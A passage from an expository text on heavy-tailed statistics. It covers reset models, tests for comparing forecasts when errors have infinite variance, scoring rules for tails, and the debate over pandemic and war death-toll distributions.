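Zanette and Manrubia illustrate resets with monthly price indices for three major food commodities from 2001 to 2012. The indices rose steeply and then fell sharply around 2008 and again around 2011. Zanette and Manrubia do not estimate a growth rate, a reset probability or a tail exponent from these prices, so the example shows only that the price curves have a shape similar to multiplicative growth with resets.

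Their own caption also lists explanations that people offered after the event, such as weather, demand for meat, biofuels and exchange rates, and cites a deterministic model by Marco Lagi and colleagues (2011) that attributes the two peaks to speculation by investors. These explanations pose a difficulty for the reset model but don't by themselves refute it, because a crash can have a definite cause and still be random to a forecaster who cannot observe that cause. The model requires that the chance of a crash not depend on the price or on how long the price has been rising.

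Speculation makes this assumption doubtful. If investors buy because prices are rising, the price moves away from what supply and demand would support, and a fall probably becomes more likely as the gap widens. Even a modest effect would change the tail. If the reset rate rose in proportion to x^0.1, the chance that a burst reaches a given height would fall off as in the earlier example where percentage growth slows with size, and every moment would be finite.

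Two crashes are far too few to show whether the risk rises with the price. Food prices also do not return to a fixed value. Zanette and Manrubia suggest a reset value that follows a trend, which would account for inflation. Their other financial examples fit the model no better. Some banks in the 1980s lost more than they had earned in their entire history, which put them well below their starting point.

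### Local extinction and recolonisation

A local population may grow for years, die out and start again from a few migrants. Zanette and Manrubia suggest that the reset model could apply to such cases, including outbreaks of parasites in scattered host populations, but they give no measured tail. In *The impact of stochastic resetting on resource allocation* (2024), Jolakoski, Trajanovski and colleagues suggest that wildfires and floods could act as resets in ecology, and they work out a model in which units also exchange resources.

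Both assumptions are probably wrong for real populations. Crowding slows the growth of large populations, which thins the tail. Small populations die out more easily than large ones, so the reset rate falls with size, which makes the tail heavier. These two effects could cancel and leave an exponent close to the predicted one, so an ecologist would have to measure growth and extinction at different population sizes before comparing exponents.

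### What a matching exponent shows

Even the simplest reset model has two rates, and the exponent α depends only on their ratio. Growth of 2% a year with resets at 3% a year gives an α of 1.5, and so does growth of 10% with resets at 15%. The two processes have the same long-run distribution, but the first takes five times as long to reach it. A researcher who measures only one rate and chooses the other to fit the exponent has not tested the model.

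Models without any resets can match the same exponent. Stojkoski and Karbevski (2022), in *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics*, describe one in which everyone's wealth grows at random and everyone pays a fraction τ of it each year into a pool that all share equally. If σ² is the yearly variance of growth, wealth relative to the average has a power-law tail with

$$\alpha=1+\frac{2\tau}{\sigma^2}.$$

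With a variance of 0.025, sharing 0.65% of wealth a year gives an α of 1.52. The model of Gabaix and colleagues gives the same α with the same variance and no sharing, if retirement comes after 30 years on average and log growth is 0.3% a year. There may also be no long-run exponent to match. Stojkoski and Karbevski cite work by Berman and colleagues in which the pooling model fits recent US wealth data best when τ is negative. Wealth then flows from poor to rich, and the distribution never settles.

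As with Champernowne's model, records that follow individuals could help distinguish pooling from resets, because pooling shrinks a large fortune gradually rather than all at once. Panel data such as the Norwegian records, which cover the same households for 27 years, could show how the largest fortunes end and whether the risk of losing one depends on its size.

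## Testing which forecast is better when errors have heavy tails

Competing models of a heavy-tailed quantity often fit its distribution about equally well, so comparing their forecasts is another way to choose between them. The usual method compares average errors, but these averages have the same problems as averages of the quantity itself, and the standard test can give a statistically significant result in favor of the worse forecast.

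### The Diebold–Mariano test

A loss function turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty, such as the squared error. Let d be the loss of forecast A minus the loss of forecast B at one time step, and d̄ the average of n such differences. The test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 divides this average by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\hat s/\sqrt n}.$$

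The estimate ŝ allows for dependence between successive differences. If the two forecasts are equally good, d has a true mean of zero and the statistic roughly follows a standard normal curve. Researchers reject equality when the statistic lies outside ±1.96, which should happen 5% of the time when the forecasts are equally good. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes the test as hugely popular for comparing pairs of forecasts. The normal approximation relies on the central limit theorem, so the test requires d to have finite variance.

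### How squared errors thicken the tail

As with returns, squaring an error halves its tail exponent, so when the errors' exponent α is between 2 and 4, the errors have finite variance but the squared errors have infinite variance.

Subtracting the losses can remove part of this heaviness. For two forecasts a and b of an outcome y,

$$(y-a)^2-(y-b)^2=(b-a)(2y-a-b).$$

If the forecasts a and b are fixed numbers, the difference in their squared errors is a constant plus a multiple of y, so its tail exponent is α, not α/2. Suppose two forecasters put the long-run mean of the running example at 9 and 11. The true mean is 10, so both are off by 1. The difference in squared error is 4x − 40, which has a true mean of zero, although each forecaster's expected squared error is infinite. Over a record, the average difference is four times the gap between the record's average and 10. The record's average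 is below 10 about nine times out of ten, and in those cases the forecast of 9 looks better.

If the gap between the forecasts grows with the outcome, taking the difference in squared error doesn't make the tail lighter. For example, one forecaster may know that r is 0.1 while another believes it is 0.12. Their one-step forecasts from the present value x differ by about 0.022x, so the difference in squared error grows as x², with a tail exponent of 0.55 and an infinite mean. Dividing each error by x before squaring solves the problem here because it keeps the differences bounded.

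### What happens to the test when the variance is infinite

Frederiksen and colleagues worked out how the statistic behaves when d has a tail exponent between 1 and 2. The sum of the differences and the square root of the sum of their squares then grow at the same rate, n^(1/α). As n grows, their ratio therefore converges to the non-normal distribution of a stable variable divided by a second random variable that depends on it. The theorem holds for dependent series, including autoregressive and GARCH series, if the dependence fades fast enough and long runs of extremes are rare.

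If extreme differences are equally common in both directions, the limiting distribution is symmetric and the usual critical values work reasonably well. In simulations of such series, the standard test rejected a true hypothesis of equality 3% to 8% of the time.

The test fails if most extremes have the same sign. When they are mostly positive, a typical record's average is too low, as in the running example, and its standard error is too small. Both errors push the statistic towards large negative values. When a record does contain an enormous positive difference, that value raises both the average and the standard error, so the statistic stays moderate. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated autoregressive series in which 90% of the extreme shocks were positive. Their formulas imply that in long series the statistic averages about −5 when α is 1.1 and about −0.6 when α is 1.5, although the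 true mean is zero. At α = 1.1, the nominal 5% test rejected true equality about 71% of the time with both 1,000 and 100,000 observations.

### Subsampling

Their remedy, subsampling, estimates the critical values from the data. It has three steps:

1. Divide the sum of all n differences by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Calculate the same ratio for every block of b successive differences, where b is about 1.5√n. A series of 10,000 values has 9,851 overlapping blocks of 150.
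3. Reject equality if the ratio for the whole series lies outside the middle 95% of the ratios for the blocks.

The method works because, if the forecasts are equally good, the ratio has nearly the same distribution, including any skew, for a long block as for the whole series. Nobody has to estimate α or know how fast the average converges. The table shows how often each test wrongly rejected equality in the skewed simulations.

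| Tail exponent of d | Standard test, 1,000 values | Standard test, 100,000 values | Subsampling, 1,000 values | Subsampling, 100,000 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 71% | 50% | 15% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 33% | 15% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

Subsampling is a clear improvement, but at α = 1.1 it still rejects three times as often as it should with 100,000 values. It also detects real differences poorly when α is close to 1. If one forecast is truly better, the ratio for the whole series is about (n/b)^(1−1/α) times the ratio for a typical block. With 10,000 values this factor is 4.1 at α = 1.5 and only 1.5 at α = 1.1.

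Below α = 1 the mean of d does not exist, and neither test can detect this. The ratio converges to a fixed distribution whatever the data, so more observations do not help. The daily variances of stock returns have a tail exponent of about 1.5, so in practice the squared errors of variance forecasts can have an exponent of about 0.75. Frederiksen and colleagues cite a working paper by Kim and colleagues that found such values in real comparisons of volatility forecasts.

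One proposed modification multiplies the standard test's ratio by the average size of the loss differences, which grows without limit if their mean is infinite or undefined. In simulations with α = 0.5 and 10,000 values, the modified test rejected the hypothesis of a zero mean 36% of the time, against 1% for the standard test. At α = 0.9, the modified test rejected it only 8% of the time. A rejection also doesn't show which forecast is better, since it may mean only that the average loss difference does not exist.

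### Forecasting the risk of the Korean won

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. They compared ten methods of forecasting the value at risk, which here is the level that the next day's return has a 5% chance of falling below. Three methods used only the returns of the last 125, 250 or 500 days. Four were GARCH models, and three were related models that update their risk estimate after each day's loss. The researchers fitted the models to data from the 1990s and evaluated the forecasts on 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025.

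They used the quantile loss, also called tick or pinball loss. For a forecast q of the level that y falls below with probability τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q. The loss rises in proportion to the error, not to its square.

In the standard test, one GARCH model, fitted with a loss function designed for tail forecasts, was significantly better than each of the other nine methods. Against the three rolling windows, the test statistics were 3.0, 3.2 and 3.8 in the GARCH model's favour. Subsampling gave ratios of 3.4, 4.0 and 5.2 for the same comparisons, but raised the critical values to 3.6, 4.9 and 6.3, so it could not reject equal performance in any of them. It still rejected equal performance between the GARCH model and most of the more complex models.

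Frederiksen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to heavy, skewed tails. For the 500-day window, the loss differences had a tail exponent of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest differences came from days when the rolling window did worse. But this skew should bias the standard test in favor of the rolling window, since a typical record contains too few of the days when the rolling window does worst. The skew therefore can't easily explain a result against the rolling window.

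Low power is a more likely explanation. The block ratios do not subtract the overall average difference, so if the GARCH model is better, they shift in its favour and raise the critical value. With blocks of 119 days and α = 1.5, the shift should be about a quarter of the full ratio, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. The reported critical ranges are centred between 0.8 and 2.1, but if the forecasts were equally good, this skew would centre them below zero. The rolling windows may well be worse, and in any case one currency provides little evidence about emerging markets in general.

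### When forecasts rarely miss

One advantage of quantile losses over squared errors is that the difference between two forecasts' losses can never exceed the gap between the forecasts, however extreme the outcome (Coelho 2026, *Comparing tail forecasts*). In the won data, the infinite variance of the loss difference must therefore come from the gap between the forecasts, which can become very wide in turbulent periods.

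The standard test can still be unreliable when the difference in loss is bounded, because nearly all the information comes from the few steps when the outcome x exceeds a forecast. Suppose two forecasters put the 99th percentile of the running example at 40 and 60. The correct value is 60, and over a long record the forecast of 60 has the lower loss by about 0.06 per step. The forecast of 40 has the lower loss by 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 when x is at most 40, but the higher loss by 0.99 × 20 = 19.8 when x is above 60.

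About two thirds of 250-step records contain no value above 40. In these records the difference is exactly 0.2 at every step, so the estimated standard error is zero and the test statistic is infinite, favouring the wrong forecast. Coelho proves a general version of this result for a broad class of interval forecasts. In long records, the probability that the standard test favours the narrower interval is at least the probability that no outcome falls outside that interval, whichever forecast is better.

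The effective sample size is thus the number of exceedances, the outcomes beyond a forecast. A 250-day window contains about six exceedances of a correct 97.5% value at risk. A 99.5% interval needs about ten times as many days as a 95% interval to produce the same number of exceedances, and Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts no test can avoid this increase. The proof uses outcomes with only two possible values, so the difficulty comes from rarity, not heavy tails. Clustering reduces the effective sample size further. In 10,000 steps of the running example, x is above 60 about 108 times, but in only about 11 separate runs.

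Coelho also compared six risk models on seven stock indices, using 250-day windows. The ranking on the remaining days contradicted 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model and 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model. A bootstrap version of the test, which estimates the critical values by resampling the data, largely removed the problem in simulations.

Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days when losses exceed the value at risk. Data alone can show that a less cautious forecast of it is worse, but showing that the forecast is better also requires an assumption about the tail of the losses. Without that assumption, a single loss not yet observed could be large enough to reverse the conclusion, however good the forecast's record.

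### Why no score can measure a tail exponent

Scoring forecasts of the tail itself cannot avoid these problems, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. A scoring function suits a property of a distribution if reporting the true value of that property, and only that value, gives the lowest expected score. Squared error suits the mean, and quantile loss suits a quantile.

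No scoring function always gives the true tail exponent the lowest expected score, because the heavier tail dominates any mixture. Mixing a distribution with α = 3 and one with α = 1.1, in any proportions, gives a distribution with α = 1.1. Suppose a suitable score existed. Reporting 3 would then give a lower expected score than reporting 1.1 for the pure α = 3 distribution, and a higher one for the pure α = 1.1 distribution. The difference between the two expected scores is linear in the mixing proportion, so it must be zero for some mixture. But that mixture has a true exponent of 1.1, so reporting 1.1 should give a strictly lower expected score, which is a contradiction. The variance has no scoring function of its own either, but it can be scored together with the mean. For the tail exponent, Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, scoring it together with any finite set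 of other quantities does not help.

The difficulty remains if we ask for a complete probability distribution instead. A scoring rule is proper if the true distribution has the lowest expected score. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under every proper scoring rule, a forecast with a much heavier tail than the true distribution can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the lowest. They construct such a forecast by mixing a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into the true one.

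The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is a widely used proper rule. It adds up, over all levels z, the squared difference between the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z and the result, which is 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 if not. Suppose the true distribution is the reset model with r = 0.2, whose tail exponent is 2.34, and the forecast puts 99% weight on that distribution and 1% on the running example. The forecast has infinite variance and gives values above 1,000 about 50 times their true probability, yet its expected CRPS is only about 0.006% worse than that of the true distribution.

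Brehmer and Strokorb suggest that this matters less in practice than it seems, since people usually want the exponent only to calculate something else, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall. Scores exist for both, although scoring expected shortfall also requires a value-at-risk forecast. Forecasters can also score the probability of exceeding a given level, but they cannot use scores to establish how the tail behaves beyond the highest level they have tested.

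### Judging forecasts only after extreme events

Newspapers and managers tend to examine forecasts after a disaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* why this rewards the wrong forecasters. If people evaluate forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". In the running example, a forecaster who knows the process gives a 0.57% chance that x will be at least 100, while another says 100% every time. Anyone who checks only the steps on which x was at least 100 will judge the second forecaster perfect and the first very poor.

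The bias also affects honest forecasters with no rival. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of someone questioning a shop's forecast after strawberries sell out by midday. Suppose half of the variance in demand is predictable and half is not, both parts are normally distributed, and the forecast captures the predictable half exactly. On days when demand is 40 boxes above average, the forecast will on average have been only 20 above, so it looks far too low even though it could not have been better. Sorting the days by forecast instead removes the bias, because when the forecast is 20 above average, demand is also 20 above on average.

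Lerch and colleagues' point does not mean that evaluators have to give ordinary and extreme outcomes equal attention. They can weight the levels z in the CRPS instead of selecting the outcomes. The threshold-weighted CRPS counts only levels above some threshold t:

$$\int_t^\infty \big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz ,$$

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and the second term is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Every outcome counts, including ordinary ones, so false alarms cost something. With t = 100, a forecaster who always says that x will be 1,000 pays 900 on each of the 99.4% of steps when x is below 100. One who gives the true distribution pays about 0.003. When x does reach 1,000, the alarmist pays nothing and the honest forecaster pays almost 900, but x is that high on only about one step in 2,000.

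*Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses this score to compare an AI weather model with a conventional high-resolution one, and calls it the most widely used threshold-weighted score. Weighting can also reveal skill that averages don't show. The paper cites a study in which a threshold-weighted squared error showed that meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated forecasts.

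### Scores that stay finite

The CRPS also suits heavy-tailed outcomes. For two fixed forecast distributions with finite means, the difference between their scores is at most twice the area between their cumulative curves, whatever the outcome. For example, the running example's long-run distribution has mean 10 and the one for r = 0.12 has mean 3.75, so the difference in CRPS between these two forecasts never exceeds 12.5, even when x reaches a million. The central limit theorem therefore applies, but large samples are needed to see enough extremes. As with quantile losses, the differences can still have heavy tails if the forecasts change with a heavy-tailed quantity.

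If the forecast distributions have infinite means, even the CRPS may be infinite. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, use a family of scores that avoids this. The β-energy score is

$$\mathbb E|X-y|^{\beta}-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|X-X'|^{\beta},$$

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution. It needs only a finite moment of order β. With β = 1 it is the CRPS, and with β = 2 it is the squared error of the forecast mean. For a quantity with α = 0.8, a forecaster could use β = 0.5.

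A lower β also changes how forecasts rank, because it gives less weight to large errors. Landsgesell and colleagues compared five artificial forecasts, including one with a small error everywhere and one that was exactly right except for a large error in one narrow range. The second ranked first at β = 0.2 and fourth at β = 2. If large errors do the most harm, a score chosen for its stability may therefore rank the wrong forecast first.

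Weighted scores have a similar weakness when used to train models. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, point out that the trained model may still give unreliable probabilities for extremes. They cite work showing that forecasts can pass the standard checks of calibration, which compare forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, and still be miscalibrated for extreme outcomes. They propose measuring the miscalibration in the tail and adding it to the score as a penalty during training.

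## What to forecast when the mean is unreliable

In June 2020 the International Institute of Forecasters asked John Ioannidis and Nassim Taleb, two well-known critics of pandemic forecasts, whether forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. Both said yes, but for nearly opposite reasons. According to the institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis, an epidemiologist, thought policymakers needed forecasts but had received unreliable ones. Taleb objected to basing decisions on single-number pandemic forecasts at all. They posted short essays, then answered each other in longer papers for the *International Journal of Forecasting*.

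### The COVID-19 exchange

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, listed forecasts that they regarded as failures, including some from earlier epidemics.

| Forecast | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| United States by the end of June 2020, with states reopening | 350,000 | 122,700 |
| Georgia in the month after reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
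| Swine flu in the UK | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |
| BSE ("mad cow disease") in the UK | 50 to 150,000 | 178, from the human form of the disease |

They blame poor data, models in which everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else, groupthink, and exponential formulas that turn small errors into huge ones. They recommend using full probability distributions, constantly checking forecasts against outcomes, and building models that also count the harm lockdowns cause. They argue that planners who consider extreme death tolls from the virus should also consider extreme tolls from the response, such as extra deaths from tuberculosis.

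The critics also forecast poorly. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, pointed out that in April Ioannidis had expected fewer than 40,000 US deaths that season. Ioannidis and his coauthors admit that forecasts by one of them failed. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* puts the later toll at more than one million US deaths and cites a World Health Organization estimate of about 15 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021.

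Taleb and colleagues reply that a single-number forecast of a pandemic's toll is a mistake even when it comes true. If the mean depends on events too rare to observe, one outcome near the forecast is no evidence that the method works, but a single extreme event can refute a model that treats it as impossible. They add that a forecast may cause people to act in ways that make it wrong, so a missed forecast may have been a useful warning. Ioannidis and colleagues worry that modellers will use this argument to excuse any error. The death toll alone can't settle that disagreement, because nobody observes what would have happened without the response.

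Their most useful argument concerns growth rates. Suppose cases grow as e^(gt), where t is the number of days ahead and the growth rate g is uncertain, with an exponential distribution of mean 1/λ. Then

$$P(e^{gt}\ge X)=P\!\left(g\ge\frac{\ln X}{t}\right)=X^{-\lambda/t}.$$

If the growth rate is exponentially distributed with rate λ, the number of cases t days ahead has a power-law tail with exponent λ/t, although the growth rate itself has a thin tail. With a mean growth rate of 5% a day, λ is 20. The tail exponent is then 2 ten days ahead and 1 twenty days ahead, so the variance is infinite from day 10 and the mean from day 20. If the growth rate is instead normally distributed, the number of cases is lognormal and has a finite mean at every horizon. Real epidemics also run out of people to infect, which keeps the mean and variance finite.

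Ioannidis and colleagues concede that extreme scenarios are a legitimate guide early in an outbreak, before the data improve, and they don't want to abandon epidemic models. Taleb and colleagues concede that some properties of heavy-tailed quantities can be estimated well, and that lockdowns can do lasting damage. They see lockdowns as a result of the failure to stop infected travellers earlier. Neither side defends single-number forecasts, and Ioannidis and colleagues say that no serious modeller would summarise a skewed distribution that way.

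Forecasts that give ranges can also be unreliable. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. While cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes, as one would expect if forecasters underestimated their uncertainty about growth. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two thirds of the models did no better than assuming case numbers would stay the same.

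### What the two thresholds rest on

Taleb and colleagues base their first threshold, α ≤ 1, on the lack of a finite mean, but the mean can still be finite over a limited horizon. In the reset model with 10% growth and r = 0.08, α is 0.87 and the long-run mean is infinite. Yet the mean is finite after any finite number of steps, and one step ahead it is 1.012x + 0.08, where x is the present value.

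They reply to a related objection that learning about a disease may change the scale of the risk but leaves the tail as it was. In the reset model, the present value does limit the tail, because a value of x cannot grow beyond xμ^h in h steps. For a pandemic, whether the present value limits the tail depends on how uncertain growth still is over the forecast period.

Their second threshold, α ≤ 2.5, depends on how much data forecasters have. Forecasters can check it by calculating the share of the mean that a typical sample misses, which is roughly n^(−(1−1/α)) for n independent draws.

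| Tail exponent | Draws until the sample misses 10% of the mean | Draws until it misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10¹¹ | 10²² |
| 1.25 | 100,000 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 2.5 | 50 | 2,200 |

An exponent of 2.5 does not mark a sudden change. For a Pareto distribution with that exponent, the standard deviation is 0.89 times the mean, so the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 9% of the mean, which many forecasters would accept.

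The rule makes more sense as a safety margin. An exponent estimated at 2.5 from 100 independent tail values has a standard error of 0.25, so the true exponent could be 2. Even if it is 2.5, the sample variance converges slowly, which makes the error bar on the mean unreliable. Clustering also reduces the effective sample size. A forecaster with a few dozen events should probably follow the rule, but one with a million nearly independent observations can ignore it when the exponent is 2.5, and even when it is 1.5 if an error of a percent or so is acceptable.

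### Alternatives to the mean

Every distribution has a median, other quantiles, and a probability of exceeding any given threshold. Expected shortfall, which here means the mean of the largest 1% of values, is finite only if the tail exponent α is above 1. If the quantity has an upper limit, its mean is finite for any α.

The table shows how much these targets differ in reliability under the reset model. It gives each target in the running example for a forecaster who estimates r by counting resets over 1,000 steps, when that estimate is one standard error too low, exactly right, or one standard error too high.

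| Target | r = 0.0905 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.1095 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Chance that x is at least 100 | 0.96% | 0.57% | 0.34% |
| 99th percentile | 97 | 60 | 41 |
| Mean of values from the 99th percentile up | infinite | 600 | 220 |
| Mean if x cannot exceed a million | 14.6 | 7.9 | 5.1 |

Expected shortfall is the average of all values at or above a chosen level X. Once x has reached X, the number of steps it has grown beyond X has the same distribution as the number of steps grown from 1. The ratio x/X therefore has the same distribution as x, with a mean of 10. Values of 60 or more average 600, and values of 1,000 or more average 10,000. Expected shortfall is therefore as hard to estimate as the mean.

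The 99th percentile and the chance of exceeding 100 are each uncertain by a factor of less than two either way, but even these need a model. A record of 1,000 steps contains about 100 bursts, and only one burst in 174 reaches 100, so more than half of such records never reach that level. The forecaster can estimate the chance of exceeding 10 by counting exceedances, but has to extend a fitted tail to estimate the chance of exceeding 100.

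A mean calculated from a fitted tail is sensitive to errors in α, especially when α is close to 1. An error of 0.01 in α changes the mean of a Pareto distribution by about 9% at α = 1.11 and by 0.3% at α = 2.5.

The last row assumes that x stops growing at a million and stays there until the next reset. The mean is then finite in all three columns, though it still varies almost threefold between them. Raising the ceiling to a billion increases the mean only from 7.9 to 9.0 in the middle column, where α is just above 1, but from 14.6 to about 22 in the first, where α is slightly below 1.

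### Yes-or-no forecasts and the size of the loss

In Taleb (2020), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, a trader tells his boss that the market will probably go up, and the boss is angry to find that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader sees no contradiction, because a fall is less likely but could be very large, so betting on it has a positive expected return.

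For thin-tailed quantities, the probability of exceeding a very high threshold K nearly determines the expected loss from exceeding it. A normal variable that exceeds K is typically only just above it, so the expected loss is close to K times the probability. For a power law, the expected loss is larger than this product by a factor that tends to α/(α − 1) as K grows, which is 1.5 at α = 3 and about 10 in the running example. Taleb concludes that there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster" under heavy tails, so predicting that one will happen gives little information about how bad it will be.

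If one forecaster uses the power law for the running example's long-run distribution and another uses the lognormal with the same chances of exceeding 10 and 100, they will have identical records on whether x exceeds each threshold. But if x exceeds 100, the first expects an average value of about 1,000 and the second about 270. An insurer who pays out x whenever it exceeds 100 would need premiums almost four times as high under the first forecast.

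Taleb and colleagues go too far when they call exceedance probabilities essentially useless for managing risk. Their favourite example is the Netherlands, which they praise for building dykes to withstand extreme sea levels. But Ioannidis and colleagues note that in densely populated areas the Dutch aim to protect against floods that occur once in 10,000 years, a standard defined by a quantile. Someone choosing the height of a wall or the number of hospital beds needs the chance that the limit is exceeded, while someone who has to pay for the damage also needs to know how far above the limit the outcome may go.

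Ioannidis and colleagues also ask whether society should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or a 0.001% chance, and at what cost. A heavy-tailed forecast has no natural worst case, so someone has to choose a percentile. Extreme-value theory does not answer their question.

### Deaths in pandemics

Much of the disagreement goes back to *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which covers 72 epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths each, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The average toll was 4.9 million and the median 76,000. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the 25 epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths. The fit gave 1/α = 1.62, so α is about 0.62.

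The standard error of 1/α is 0.52. Within two standard errors, α could be anywhere from 0.38 to 1.7, so the data don't establish an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge in a footnote that the mean might be finite, but prefer to treat it as infinite. Their estimate of 1/α always stayed above 1 when they changed each toll at random by up to 20%, and when they removed up to seven epidemics. The estimate is therefore robust to errors in the historical figures, but 25 epidemics may still be too few to establish an infinite mean.

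Ioannidis and colleagues object that the sample contains only the most famous outbreaks, and that the tail would be less heavy if it included the many small ones that left no record. Adding small outbreaks would not change α, which describes only how quickly the probability falls with size among the largest outbreaks, but it would lower the estimated chance that a new outbreak becomes very large. In the list, 35% of epidemics that reached 1,000 deaths went on to exceed 200,000. If a thousand outbreaks had reached 1,000 deaths, as Ioannidis and colleagues think likely, and the list had missed none of the big ones, that share would be 2.5%.

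Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, makes the stronger objection that a lognormal distribution fits the same data just as well, and that it fits all 72 epidemics while a power law fits only the largest. The estimated α rises with the threshold, from 0.34 above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 above 360,000 and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. Samples that Corral simulated from the lognormal showed the same rise. The list of epidemics also has gaps: it contains only the Black Death between 735 and 1485, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics that Corral found with more than 10,000 deaths.

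Corral doesn't rule out a power law and gives a reason to expect one. In a simple model in which each infected person infects R others on average, total deaths follow a power law with α = 1/2 when R is exactly 1. If countries act when an epidemic grows large and relax when it shrinks, they may hold R close to 1.

The two distributions give very different means. When COVID-19 had killed about a million people, Corral calculated the expected final toll as a mathematical exercise. It was about 109 million under the lognormal and infinite under a power law with α below 1. Past epidemics that killed at least a million people had an average toll of about 20 million.

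Quantiles are more informative than the mean here. The distribution Cirillo and Taleb fitted has an infinite mean, but it implies that half of epidemics that reach a million deaths end below about 4 million and one in ten exceeds about 63 million. It gives such an epidemic a 24% chance of reaching at least 15 million deaths, the later estimate of excess deaths. In the historical list, 5 of the 18 epidemics that reached a million deaths also reached 15 million.

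### Can a bounded toll have an infinite mean?

No epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean is finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore call it only apparently infinite, and estimate what they call the shadow mean. If Y is the toll, L its smallest possible value and H the world population, they transform each toll into

$$Z=L-H\ln\frac{H-Y}{H-L}.$$

For tolls far below H, Z is almost equal to Y, but as Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. They fit the heavy-tailed distribution to Z, which has no ceiling, then convert back and calculate the mean of Y.

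They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths above the 200,000 threshold, compared with 13.9 million for the recorded epidemics above it, and an overall mean of 7 million. The calculation seems to adjust twice for the epidemics below the threshold. The 20.1 million comes from a scale parameter they had already reduced to account for those epidemics, so it is an average over all epidemics of at least 1,000 deaths. With the scale they fitted to the largest epidemics, their formula gives a mean of about 57 million above the threshold. The overall mean is then about 20 million, which is four times the sample average instead of 1.4 times.

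This correction strengthens the warning about sample averages, but the shadow mean is also very uncertain. With the scale fixed, lowering 1/α by one standard error reduces the shadow mean from 57 million to 14 million, and raising it by one standard error increases the shadow mean to 147 million. If no epidemic could kill more than a billion people, the shadow mean would be about 25 million.

Corral points out that the transformation barely changes the data. Even the Black Death, the largest toll, goes from 137.5 to 138.7 million. The fit is therefore practically the same as an unlimited power-law fit, and the finite mean depends on the assumed ceiling and on how the tail bends as it approaches it. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) describes how, when α is below 1, the sample mean a researcher sees in practice keeps growing as data accumulate. Both sides are right, because the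 mean is finite but 72 epidemics provide almost no information about the part of the distribution that determines it.

### Deaths in wars

Cirillo and Taleb had developed the shadow mean for war deaths, where the same problem arises. Aaron Clauset, who helped develop the standard method for fitting power laws, avoided the mean in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and estimated a tail exponent of 0.53 for those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths. This implies a heavier tail than Newman's exponent of 0.80, which was for a different measure of war intensity. With an exponent of 0.53, the probability that a war exceeds a given size falls by only 31% when that size doubles.

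Clauset wanted to know whether the relative peace since 1945 shows that large wars have become rarer. He simulated many histories in which the frequency of wars and the distribution of their sizes stayed constant, rather than comparing average deaths before and after 1945, because that difference would mostly reflect the two world wars. Periods like the violent years from 1914 to 1945 and the long peace after them were fairly common in these histories. He calculated that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

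The risk may still have changed. With so heavy a tail, ninety-five wars are too few to detect even a substantial improvement, and people who believe that trade or nuclear deterrence has made war less likely have other evidence to draw on. But several decades without a large war are a weak basis for forecasting fewer large wars.

### Dragon kings

So far we have assumed that the largest events are rare outcomes of the same process that produces the small ones. Sornette argued in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009) that some events, which he calls "dragon kings", are too large for the power law that fits the rest. Paris is an example among French cities. He believes that a separate mechanism, often a feedback that strengthens as the event grows, produces dragon kings and may give warning signs.

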